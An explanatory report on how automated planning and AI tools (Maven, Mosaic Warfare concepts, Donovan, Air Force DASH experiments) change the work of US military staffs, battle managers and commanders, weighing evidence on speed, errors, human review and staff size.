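# How automated planning and tasking of forces changes military staffs and the expertise of commanders

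## Who plans and tasks forces today, and what a machine would take over

Automated planning and tasking of forces means using software to work out which military units should carry out a commander's tasks, when, and with what tactics. In the United States, people do most of this work today. Headquarters staffs plan operations hours or days ahead, and specialists called battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Under some American concepts, a machine would do much of this work, while commanders would set aims and approve plans.

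Automating planning affects expertise as well as speed. Officers learn tactics partly by making plans and seeing how they turn out, so if a machine made the plans, future commanders would lose some of the practice that teaches them to judge a plan. How much that matters depends on what people do now and which parts of that work the machine would take over.

### Commanders, staffs and battle managers

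A commander is the officer who has the authority to direct a force and answers for the result. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) uses the US Defense Department's definition of command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over the forces assigned to a mission. Simonetti and Tripodi point out that an order comes after a long process of gathering and analyzing information, taking stock of resources, planning and coordinating. Afterwards, somebody has to supervise the execution and assess whether the plan worked.

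In all but the smallest units, the staff does much of that. The staff is the group of officers and enlisted people who gather information, draft plans and turn the commander's decisions into orders. During planning, it mainly produces courses of action. Each is a complete proposal for carrying out a task, covering the units, their tactics, their movement and the timing. Staffs ordinarily draft several, play each one through against the enemy's likely responses, compare them and recommend one. The commander then chooses one, amends one or sends the staff back to work.

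Battle managers come in later, when the plan is being carried out. In the U.S. Air Force they work at consoles in radar aircraft and ground stations, matching aircraft to targets and threats as the situation changes. The *Air Force Officer Classification Directory* (2025) lists real-time targeting, airspace control, identifying friend and foe, and applying the rules of engagement among their duties. It also requires them to know flight theory, weapons control, meteorology and joint mission tactics.

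Major Greg Elliott, interviewed in *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo* (Brown, 2025), thinks the most important thing in the job is to set the right priorities, and that this comes with repetition: "The more you do that, the better you get." Brown writes for an Air Force public affairs office, so the remark shows how the service understands the job but does not measure how anyone learns it.

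### One air operation, from aim to flight

Air operations show the division of labor clearly because the U.S. Air Force has written down who does each step, at what rank and with what background. Its manual *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024) is binding on air operations centers, the headquarters from which an air commander runs a campaign. A center has five divisions: strategy, combat plans, combat operations, intelligence and reconnaissance, and air mobility. Smaller operations may leave some teams unstaffed.

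The center's main product is the air tasking order, which assigns each unit the missions it will fly. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*, one order normally covers 24 hours, and detailed planning generally begins 72 hours before the order takes effect. A center therefore has five orders under way at any moment, with some being planned, one being carried out and others being assessed.

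Suppose the joint force commander, who commands land, sea and air forces together, wants to stop an enemy's coastal missile batteries from firing on shipping.

The air component commander, who runs air operations for the joint force commander, recommends how much of the air effort should go to attacking the enemy's missile batteries and how much to other purposes, such as supporting ground troops. The joint force commander decides. The strategy division then writes a daily directive that breaks the attack on the batteries into tactical tasks and ranks them. It might put the radars that guide the missiles ahead of the launchers. This step already requires tactical knowledge, because the planner has to judge how the batteries fight and where they are weak.

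The Army, Navy and other components nominate targets. In the combat plans division, a targeting team under a lieutenant colonel screens the nominations and ranks them in a draft list. The team draws on pilots, other aircrew, battle managers and intelligence specialists, and it must be able to trace every target to one of the commander's aims. Specialists also work out which weapon, fuse and point of impact would produce the effect the commander wants. Someone has to judge, for instance, whether a strike on a generator would silence a radar for long enough.

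**The attack plan.** The next team does most of the force tasking, the matching of units to tasks. Its job is to find "the optimal combination of target, platform, weapon, and timing" and set it out as a master air attack plan. Its members are majors and lieutenant colonels from the different aircraft and weapon systems in the theater, and the U.S. Air Force wants each to bring particular knowledge of a system. The team's chief should be a qualified mission commander and know the theater's war plans in depth.

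For the missile batteries, this team must decide which aircraft will jam the radars, where the tankers can safely orbit, in what order the strike aircraft will arrive, and what to do if the launchers have moved. Databases hold some of the information it needs, such as ranges and fuel loads. The team also relies on tacit tactical knowledge, which is practical knowledge of what works in a fight that its holder cannot fully put into words. An officer who has flown the jamming aircraft may see at once that a timetable is too tight but struggle to state the rule it breaks.

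The team briefs its plan to the air component commander, who approves it or asks for changes. The present system resembles the proposed one in that the senior commander approves a plan without having made it. But the present planners have tactical experience of their own, and the commander can question them about it.

A production team that includes many enlisted technicians merges the attack plan with airlift and other missions, checks the data, and sends out the tasking order with special instructions and airspace rules. This work requires accuracy more than tactical judgment. Like the planning before it, it relies heavily on software, but the programs mainly store, convert and transmit what the planners have chosen.

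**Changes in flight.** Once the order takes effect, the combat operations division runs it and changes it when a target is no longer valid, when a more important one appears, or when the enemy threatens friendly forces. The chief of combat operations, a lieutenant colonel or colonel, approves the changes. Battle managers closer to the fight direct the aircraft, and commanders may delegate some of the decisions to them.

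If a launcher appears on a road where nobody expected it, the battle manager must decide within minutes whether to divert the nearest strike aircraft. The decision depends on whether the aircraft has enough fuel, whether its bombs suit a moving vehicle, and how much harm it would do to leave the original target alone. The planners weighed the same considerations two days earlier, with more information and much more time.

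After the missions, an assessment team judges what they achieved, and the chief of combat operations tells the planners about any serious problems in carrying out the order so that they can improve later orders. Under the manual's procedures, an officer on the attack-plan team therefore makes a plan, sees it tested and hears what went wrong every day of a campaign. The manual prescribes this feedback but offers no evidence of how much the planners learn from it.

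### The 2020 proposal

In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) set out a different division of labor, which they call human command and machine control. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense policy institute, published the study, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, sponsored it. The concept of mosaic warfare originated at DARPA, and Patt had earlier been deputy director of the office that launched it. The study is therefore well informed, but it was written by people with a stake in the idea, and its claims about benefits should be read with that in mind.

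Mosaic warfare means fighting with many small units that commanders combine and recombine as needed. Today's forces rely on a small number of expensive ships, aircraft and formations, each with its own sensors, weapons and command equipment. Clark and colleagues would replace some of these with cheaper units that do one or two things each. A frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers, or one fighter directing a group of drones and missiles might replace two fighters.

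A force like that can carry out a given task in far more ways. Clark argues in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* that staff-driven planning is too slow to build courses of action from so many pieces, and that hurried staffs would fall back on doctrine or habit, which an enemy can predict. The claim about speed is close to arithmetic, since the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of units. His prediction that staffs would fall back on doctrine or habit needs separate evidence, because it concerns how planners behave under pressure.

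After settling on an overall approach to the operation, the commander would type a set of task orders into the machine control system, each stating what is to be done. Clark and colleagues describe in most detail a simplified version that they built for wargames. In it, a task order gives the nature and context of the task, its priority, timing and location, and the risk the commander will accept. The commander also enters an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.

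Next the system lists the units it can reach. Clark and colleagues expect an enemy to jam communications, so they would have a commander control whichever forces the available links can reach, while keeping the number small enough for one person to manage. The commander then picks which of the listed units the system may use.

The system then queries those units, and they "bid" on the tasks by sending data about their fitness for each one, including their distance, relevant capabilities and physical condition. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-sharing app, which gives a trip to the driver who has a suitable car and can arrive soonest. The military version is harder because a task usually needs several units at once, one to find the target, one to direct the attack and one to strike. The value of a bid therefore depends on what the unit would contribute to the whole chain.

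The system assigns units in order of priority, so a high-priority task can take a unit that would make more difference on a lower-priority one. Suppose, as an invented example, that jamming a radar ranks first, searching for launchers ranks second, and two drones are free. Drone A scores 0.90 for jamming and 0.80 for searching. Drone B scores 0.85 for jamming and 0.30 for searching. An auction that goes down the list gives the jamming to A, the best bidder, and leaves the search to B, which is bad at it. Swapping them would lower the jamming score by 0.05 and raise the search score by 0.50.

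An experienced planner would probably make the swap. A more sophisticated system might find it too, since Clark and colleagues want theirs to simulate whole plans and offer alternatives. But with a plain auction, the commander would have to notice the weakness and then reverse the priorities or withdraw a unit. Ranking the tasks affects the tactics as well as setting the aims, so a commander who does not understand how may get a poor plan from sensible instructions.

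The system uses the assignments to build one or more courses of action, each specifying the group of units, their tactics and their movements for every task. The stand-in for the system used in the wargames offered three at a time. The commander and any remaining staff check that the courses of action are consistent with the strategy and with guidance from above. This review limits how many tasks one commander can handle. If none of the options is acceptable, the commander changes the task orders and runs the system again. Commanders in the games could not reject the machine's plans and put one together by hand, a rule meant to keep them from returning to familiar tactics.

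Clark and colleagues concede that repeated reruns could lose some of the speed that justifies the system. Units may move, lose contact or be destroyed while the commander deliberates. Clark and colleagues still expect the delay to be much shorter than in ordinary planning.

Once the commander approves a course of action, orders go out to the units, which report back when they finish, when they cannot go on, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force. Clark and colleagues foresee the system only supporting decisions at first, while people scrutinize its recommendations and human staffs issue the orders. Later, as users came to trust the results, the system would issue orders and manage their execution itself. It would not choose its own tasks or approve its own plans at either stage.

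Clark and colleagues state that the underlying systems had yet to be built as of 2020. For their games, they assumed that engineers had solved the problems of logistics, communications, machine control and autonomous vehicles. Their account describes a design and does not show how well a working version would plan.

### What commanders would gain, and which jobs would change

Apart from speed, the main benefit Clark and colleagues promise commanders is more time for operational art, which means arranging many separate actions so that together they serve the aims of a campaign. They write that commanders now often spend most of their time devising tactics against specific targets. But under the Air Force's own procedures, teams of majors and lieutenant colonels devise the tactics and the air component commander approves them. In a large air headquarters, then, automation would mostly save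 the planners' time. The promise better fits junior commanders with little or no staff, who have to work out tactics themselves.

Human command and machine control also formally keeps the final decision with a person, as Simonetti and Tripodi think it must. They use Air Force colonel John Boyd's model, which divides a fight into a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They think machines will speed up observing, orienting and acting, while deciding will still require human judgment and professional experience. But the staff's work of drafting and comparing options falls mostly under orienting, and that work is one of the ways officers now gain the experience they need to decide.

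Reviewing the plans would also be demanding. The system could search through combinations that no staff would consider, so some of its plans would look unfamiliar. Clark and colleagues count this as an advantage because such plans would surprise the enemy too, but a reviewer could not check them against doctrine. Clark and colleagues suggest that the system explain itself, for example with a diagram of the planned movements and the communications that the plan depends on.

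The table compares the proposal with the jobs in an air operations center. The sorting is inferred from the steps the system would perform, and it assumes the system works as its designers hope.

| Planning job | Who does it now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims, priorities and acceptable risk | Commanders, with the strategy division | Stays human, in the form of task orders |
| Estimating the enemy's strength | Commanders, with intelligence staff | Stays human, as an input to the system |
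| Deciding which forces to use | Commanders, with planners | Stays human, within a list that the system draws up |
| Comparing courses of action | Planning staff | Becomes checking of the machine's proposals |
| Redirecting forces during the fight | Combat operations staff and battle managers | Becomes checking at first; the system may later manage execution |
| Drafting courses of action | Planning staff | Disappears as a human job |
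| Matching units, weapons and timing to tasks | Master air attack plan team | Disappears as a human job |
| Compiling and sending orders | Order production team | Stays human at first, then disappears |

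## What happens to headquarters staffs

When software takes over part of a staff's work, the commander may get the same work from fewer people, or keep everyone and plan faster or produce more plans. Either choice creates new jobs, because somebody has to check the software's output, keep its data current and give it instructions.

If a planner no longer needs an hour to format an order, the commander can put that hour toward cutting a post, producing another order or thinking harder about the present one, but can use it for only one of these. Participants in American debates about staff size often overlook this choice and treat evidence that a staff works faster as evidence that it could be smaller.

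Staff work in much of the Pentagon has changed little so far. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) writes that staff officers there still make charts, write papers and give briefings much as their predecessors did in 1956. Canter has held such posts and thinks agencies can automate much of the work, but warns that uneven adoption would leave offices that depend on each other working at very different speeds. Field headquarters have automated more, especially in targeting, which means finding and checking targets and assigning weapons to them.

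### Whether 20 people can replace 2,000

The most quoted evidence for smaller staffs concerns the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a single map, marks possible targets and helps the staff choose a weapon for each.

The original account is *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of the Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand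 staff members."

The two numbers seem to measure different things. Twenty is the size of a cell, while 2,000 is the number of people whose work benefited a cell, which suggests that it includes supporting staff elsewhere. The corps also had outside support from people not counted in the 20. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, and a national intelligence agency ran the wider Maven program.

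The conditions also differed, since the Iraq cell worked in a war and the corps fired at practice targets. Probasco does not say whether "performance" means speed, the number of targets or accuracy, and she cites no source for the comparison. She mainly interviewed people involved in the project, and she also visited one exercise. She wanted to explain how the corps got the software built, and included the staffing figures as background.

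Later writers have made the claim sound firmer. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes that the corps did the job with "only 20 soldiers instead of 2,000." In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, quotes Probasco's passage and calls it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. It may well be, but only because there are so few other public measures.

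Maven very probably saves labor. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described people moving detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Both men have reasons to praise Maven, and Cukor's percentages sound like a rough impression. Still, copying data between systems is work that software can easily automate. A hundredfold cut in staff is a much larger claim, and it covers only targeting.

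Some of the saving also goes back into checking. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in the corps's evaluations as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Maven has changed a good deal since, and no newer public figures show whether the gap has closed.

### More targets in Iran

Maven's largest public test was the 2026 war with Iran. According to CSIS, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These comparisons are hard to reconcile. If headquarters in 2003 came close to half the Iran tempo without Maven, the tenfold figure must have a different baseline, which CSIS does not give.

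Neither account gives the number of people who did the work. The campaign is therefore evidence that staffs with Maven can handle a great many targets in a day, but not that they need fewer people to do so.

Automation may have increased the need for some headquarters staff. American targeting doctrine requires positive identification of a target, an estimate of the harm to civilians weighed against military necessity, and a legal review before the commander approves a strike. If these steps took 30 minutes of staff time per target (an invented figure), a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working 12-hour shifts. Project Maven has reportedly reached 5,000 targets in a single day, which would take more than 200 people at the same rate. Software that finds targets faster creates more review work unless the commander limits the number of targets or the reviewers spend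 less time on each.

Staffs can do much of this work before a war begins, so the first day's total is weak evidence of how long they spent on each target. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. A cell of 20 working at that rate would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision.

Kane and Chaudhry fear that review at such speeds would become a formality. They cite a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that Israeli reviewers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had flagged. The Israeli military disputes parts of that report. No comparable figure has been published for American reviewers in the Iran campaign, and Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in that campaign were correct.

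A count of targets also measures only the staff's output. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. If that is right, headquarters became much better at producing targets, but this did not achieve the war's aims, which Maven was never meant to choose.

### Faster orders at Fort Polk

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used the time it saved differently during an exercise at the Army's training center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on its staff, described the experience in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (2026), published by West Point's Modern War Institute.

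Twelve hours into planning a defense, a brigade's lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through the operation. He covered the terrain, the routes, the objectives, the positions from which some units would support others, and what the brigade would do if events went differently. The intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription tool recorded the 20-minute discussion. An AI tool then worked from the transcript, and 30 minutes later the staff had a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct Army format.

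The half hour covers only the writing. The officers had already spent half a day working out the plan, and they still had to check the draft. The brigade produced three orders, each taking about 23 hours from start to finish. The Army wants a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinate units. If an operation starts 72 hours after the division's order arrives, the brigade has 24 hours to produce its own order, which is just enough.

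The captains believe most brigades take considerably longer in these exercises. They give no figures for other brigades, and the staff did not repeat the exercise without the tools, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The staff also saved time on similar clerical work. When the division's order arrived, a tool extracted the tasks, restrictions and deadlines, and the staff sent its battalions a usable warning order within an hour. After the officers settled the plan, another tool drafted the timelines and coordination tables, which a staff otherwise has to correct by hand after every change. The brigade's executive officer also used a tool to generate awkward questions for a staff meeting. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

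The officers kept the tactical thinking for themselves. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer built the courses of action together at the map, working out which action would decide the fight, where to concentrate combat power and what the reserve would do. The commander set the intent and accepted the risks, and officers authorized fires and signed the orders.

The captains call this boundary the most important finding of the exercise, but they chose it themselves. Since nobody asked the software for courses of action, the exercise could not show whether it would have produced good ones. Clark and colleagues would automate this step, which the brigade left to its officers. The Fort Polk exercise therefore supports having officers devise the plan and software write it down, which is a more modest division of labor than human command and machine control.

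The captains do not report a smaller staff either. They valued the saved hours because the commander and staff could use them to understand the problem and judge the plan. If the Army had cut the staff in proportion to the time saved, there would have been no extra hours for this work.

### Checking, data and other new work

Much of the new work at Fort Polk was checking the tools' output. The tools got unit names wrong, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that units use to coordinate their movement) and invented plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order. Some calculated movement times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Any of these mistakes in a published order could have led friendly units to fire on each other or miss a meeting point. The mistakes were harder to notice because the prose around them was polished and correct in style.

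The section chiefs caught these errors because they checked everything. The captains want every brigade to name a person to validate each kind of document and to keep one authoritative version of each. They think a brigade that adopts the tools without these rules is worse off than one that has no tools.

Officers find it harder to check a machine's answer when they see it before they have thought of their own. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the Army War College in July 2025. Both used Scale AI's Donovan platform, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network in the staff officers' game.

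That game, set in the Pacific, took place on July 18 during a course for officers who serve on theater army staffs, the headquarters that run Army operations across a region. As soon as the organizers allowed it, one team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The team built on it and took 30 minutes of play to notice the problem. Even then, one member defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

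On July 1, students who were new Army strategists worked with Donovan, a generative AI tool, on an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Taiwan was not mentioned in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's answers. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models cannot, by design, reason to conclusions that have no precedent in their data. One session is too little evidence for a claim about all such models, especially as the students missed Taiwan too. The students' final policy was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so officers do not always stay close to the tool's first answer.

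Other experiments, with theater army staff officers in US Army Northern Command, found language models unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering material beyond a certain length. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore reject any large reorganization of staffs around AI agents for now. An agent is software that carries out a chain of steps toward a goal with little supervision, so an early error can spoil every later step.

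These technical failures from 2025 are poor evidence of what current systems can do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models of late 2026 calculate far better, use other software for what they cannot do themselves, and work with much longer documents. The Pacific team's behavior will probably stay relevant for longer, because officers using a model that is right more often have more reason to accept its plan and less practice in catching its mistakes. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and two exercises cannot show how common such behavior is.

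Staffs also need people to maintain the data. During the Iran war, an American strike hit a school and killed 156 people, including 120 children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases in the targeting system rather than a distinct AI error. A faster staff will have less time to question an outdated entry. The quality of the output also depends on the people who prepare the input. Richards and Arrington (2026) point out in *The Machine Staff* that in a 2025 Air Force experiment with planning software, the vendor with the best result had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative material beforehand.

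Some soldiers have begun to build the software themselves. An intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division made tools inside Maven that combine personnel, equipment and property records, and its leaders told the news site DefenseScoop that the tools reduce staff work. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon as a whole has too few machine-learning engineers and too few operators trained to spot plausible but false statements from a model.

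*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), an Army War College monograph, argues that AI redistributes the thinking among people, data, tools and procedures, as well as speeding up existing staff work. In Pfaff's account, commanders and staffs spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it, judging how uncertain it is and deciding what to do. If Cukor's percentages are roughly right, halving the time analysts spend on assembly would free about 16 times as many hours as they used to spend on analysis. What happened at Fort Polk suggests that checking would take up much of that time.

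Pfaff also thinks the usual grounds for trusting a tool, such as its reliability, transparency and past performance, are not enough for systems that work by probability and often cannot show their reasoning. Pfaff would instead ask whether the way a system represents the situation, draws inferences and adapts fits the situation well enough to support sound judgment. Officers need to understand the situation independently of the system to answer that question. Pfaff's theory is therefore an argument for experienced staffs, though not necessarily large ones.

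### Staffs designed around software

If the work changes this much, headquarters may need a different structure as well as a different size. Most Western staffs still follow a pattern from Napoleon's time, with separate sections for functions such as personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics. In *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), an article for The Conversation, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS describes a trap in which armies keep adding people to solve increasingly complex problems.

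*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) compares three alternatives. The Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for the study. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, and the researchers used the company's Donovan platform.

The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections but shrinks each to a small team with its own agent. For example, the intelligence agent sends its estimate of what the enemy will do straight to the agent that plans artillery and missile fire, and people review the results. In the Relational Staff, each cluster of agents covers every staff function and develops a complete plan. A human "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans. In the Adaptive Staff, a small team works with a planning agent. Other agents test its plans against supplies, readiness and likely enemy movements and send back corrections, so the plan keeps changing.

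To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same prompts and a library of more than 200 texts on military staffs, doctrine and social theory. The models worked out how each staff might function, listed its strengths and weaknesses, and scored it against three campaigns from Chinese doctrine. Each design received 90 scores, with these averages:

| Chinese campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
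|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Long-range strikes on key targets | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Amphibious landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as reported | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer write in their summary that the Adaptive Staff scored highest in every scenario, but the Relational Staff scored highest in the landing. The overall score they report for the Adaptive Staff also looks wrong. It doesn't match the average of that design's three campaign scores, which is 4.23, whereas the other designs' overall scores do match their averages. The Adaptive Staff would still rank first with 4.23.

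The bigger difficulty is that no staff took part in the scoring. The models that helped create the designs also scored them. The 90 scores are repeated ratings from three models, so the statistically significant differences show that the models consistently rated some descriptions above others, but not which headquarters would fight better. Officers discussed the models' output in three workshops of about ten people each, which gives the written analysis some grounding in experience, but they did not try running a headquarters on any of the designs.

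Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative and want years of experiments to follow, but they also list as a finding that smaller staffs produced workable options faster than larger traditional ones. The scoring included no traditional staff, so it cannot support that finding.

The study is more useful on what a small staff would require of its members. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers who can audit the machine's recommendations and take control when the network fails. They want the software to record how agents reached their advice, and they propose a new qualification for mid-career officers who manage the agents. They warn that the Relational Staff would break down under a commander too inexperienced to ask the right questions, and that its few trained switchers would be valuable targets. They also concede that officers who use agents risk losing what they gain from the painful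 process of planning.

### The argument over cutting staffs now

The best reason to shrink headquarters is survival rather than productivity. A large headquarters is slow to coordinate and easy to find by its vehicles, tents and radio signals. Jensen and Strohmeyer point out that Chinese doctrine calls for paralyzing American forces by attacking the networks they use to make decisions, and they expect an enemy to destroy staffs that cannot disperse, perhaps in the opening strikes. Richards and Arrington likewise see AI as a chance to build smaller, more expert staffs that disperse more easily and emit fewer signals. On this view, a small staff could be worth having even if it planned somewhat worse, provided that it survived.

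But an enemy who can find headquarters can also jam their communications. The brigade at Fort Polk used its tools on an unclassified network that nobody was attacking, and the captains advise staffs to assume that connections will fail and to rehearse planning without the software. In another invented example, software takes over the work of 40 people in a staff of 100, and the Army cuts the staff to 60. When the link goes down, those 60 have to do the work of 100, whereas the original staff would lose only the extra speed the software gave it.

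Richards and Arrington similarly argue that a small staff may lack the spare people to carry on when a section chief becomes a casualty in the middle of a crisis. They would therefore shrink the part of the staff that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and answers for it. This is a sensible place to start, but the two parts overlap. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs who answered for the drafts could spot errors in them partly because they knew how to produce such documents.

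Probasco, whose report supplied the figure of 20 people, has since written about how the growing use of AI could harm military decision-making and human judgment (*How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, Foreign Affairs, August 2026). Her earlier comparison is not enough evidence to justify staff cuts based on efficiencies already achieved.

The Pentagon has weakened one of the offices that might have supplied it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

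Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon choose one headquarters as a testbed for different staff designs. To settle the question of staff size, the trial would have to give comparable problems to three groups: a full staff without the software, a full staff with it, and a reduced staff with it. It would also have to cut the connection partway through. Observers could count the errors each staff caught and the hours it took.

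## What happens to battle managers

The public evidence on battle managers is better than the evidence on headquarters staffs, because the U.S. Air Force has compared crews working with and without planning software. It has held at least five experiments in Las Vegas since April 2025. In those with published results, software took seconds or minutes to propose what crews took much longer to work out by hand. It is less clear how good the proposals were, and the experiments were not designed to show how many battle managers the service would need if it bought the software.

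### The decisions in the job

In the earlier example of the launcher on the road, the battle manager has to recognize what it is and what the force could do about it, which might mean attacking it, jamming its communications or only watching it. The rules of engagement may forbid some of these options, and the chance to act may last only minutes.

The battle manager next decides which aircraft and weapon suit the target. Captain Steven Mohan, an air battle manager, explains in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that a complicated task may need two weapons on different aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link, and that finding this combination is slow. The battle manager then assigns the task to particular crews and deconflicts it, checking that their routes, weapons and jamming will not interfere with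 anyone else's. If the launcher drives off or an aircraft runs short of fuel, the battle manager has to reassign the crews and work through the same decisions again.

The Air Force has its own, finer breakdown, the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed. It divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The 13 include reading orders and plans, improving the crew's understanding of the situation, and coordinating with others. In FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*, Zall said that analysts who watched Air Force commands at work could record how they made decisions but could not tell whether the process was good. His team therefore tried to set out what any battle manager must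 decide, whatever the organization or equipment.

The announced experiments cover four of the 13: what to do about an object, which unit to use, what complete course of action to follow, and how to position and supply forces. Software therefore proposes answers for perceiving and matching. It also does part of the deconflicting, since the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) asked for tools that highlight conflicts between desired effects, such as when one officer wants to jam a radio that another is listening to. One experiment included a form of reassigning, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. Assigning has changed least, because the battle manager still chooses from the software's list.

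### From single decisions to whole plans

The Air Force calls the experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasts about two weeks. Programmers watch battle managers work through a simulated fight, write software with their advice, and then test it on further problems. The scenarios are unclassified so that companies and allies can take part.

| Round | Decision tested | Operators | Software teams |
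|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What to do about an object | American and Canadian | Four companies, one military team |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which unit or weapon to use | American | Six companies, one military team |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | A complete course of action | American, Canadian and British | Six companies, one military team |
| MASH, May 2026 | The three decisions above, in sequence | U.S. Air Force and Space Force | Six companies, one military team |
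| DASH, planned for July 2026 | How to position and supply forces | U.S. Air Force and Space Force | Several companies |

Nearly all the published results come from the officials who run the program or from Deb Henley, who writes for Air Force public affairs. The choice of results probably favors the software.

In DASH 1, the crews had to work out which actions, from attack to rescue to resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable for each object in the scenario. They first ran a scenario with their existing tools. After the programmers had written their software, the crews used it in a similar scenario. The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted to know how many chances to act the teams caught or missed, how fast they decided, how many errors they made, and how confident the operators were in the answers.

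Henley (2025), in *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming*, reports that average decision time fell to about a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone did and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the program at the time, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error." If Cannon meant the error rate, the software would also have produced about three times as many wrong solutions.

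The crews also used the software second, after practicing on one scenario and spending days explaining to programmers how they make decisions. That preparation alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster, but it could account for part of the gain. A better test would have had half the crews start with the software.

The second round, DASH 2, tested the choice of a weapon system for a given target. Senior Airman Besner Carranza told DefenseScoop that when a task arrived, the software produced a ranked list of the units in the area that could carry it out, often with reasons. Carranza's crew had needed about 10 minutes per task without it.

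The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working without it. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to read those for a single problem, so in practice only the top few matter, and ranking the options well is more useful than generating a long list.

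Officials have given several figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who succeeded Cannon, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude said they produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used Claude's numbers to calculate a 400-fold difference per option. Claude's figures cover only the time taken to produce the options, and a battle manager would still need time to choose one.

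Claude also said that some of the machines' plans would not have worked. According to the official account, the software was about as accurate as people. The account adds that one tool's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. Both accounts can be true, since the crews made mistakes too.

Claude's example was a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software proposed without allowing for cloud. This error is an omission, so the word "hallucinations" in the headline of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes it poorly. A hallucination is an invented fact, such as a squadron that does not exist, and someone who knows the force may spot it. In Claude's example, every fact in the plan could be true and the plan would still fail, and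 the reviewer would have to think of the weather unprompted to catch the error.

The Air Force's notice for DASH 2, on BidNet Direct, had asked for tools that expose the uncertainties, gaps and conflicts in each match. A tool that did so reliably would have flagged the cloud. Mohan reported other failures, including inaccurate results and messages that the tools did not recognize, and thought the Air Force could organize its data better.

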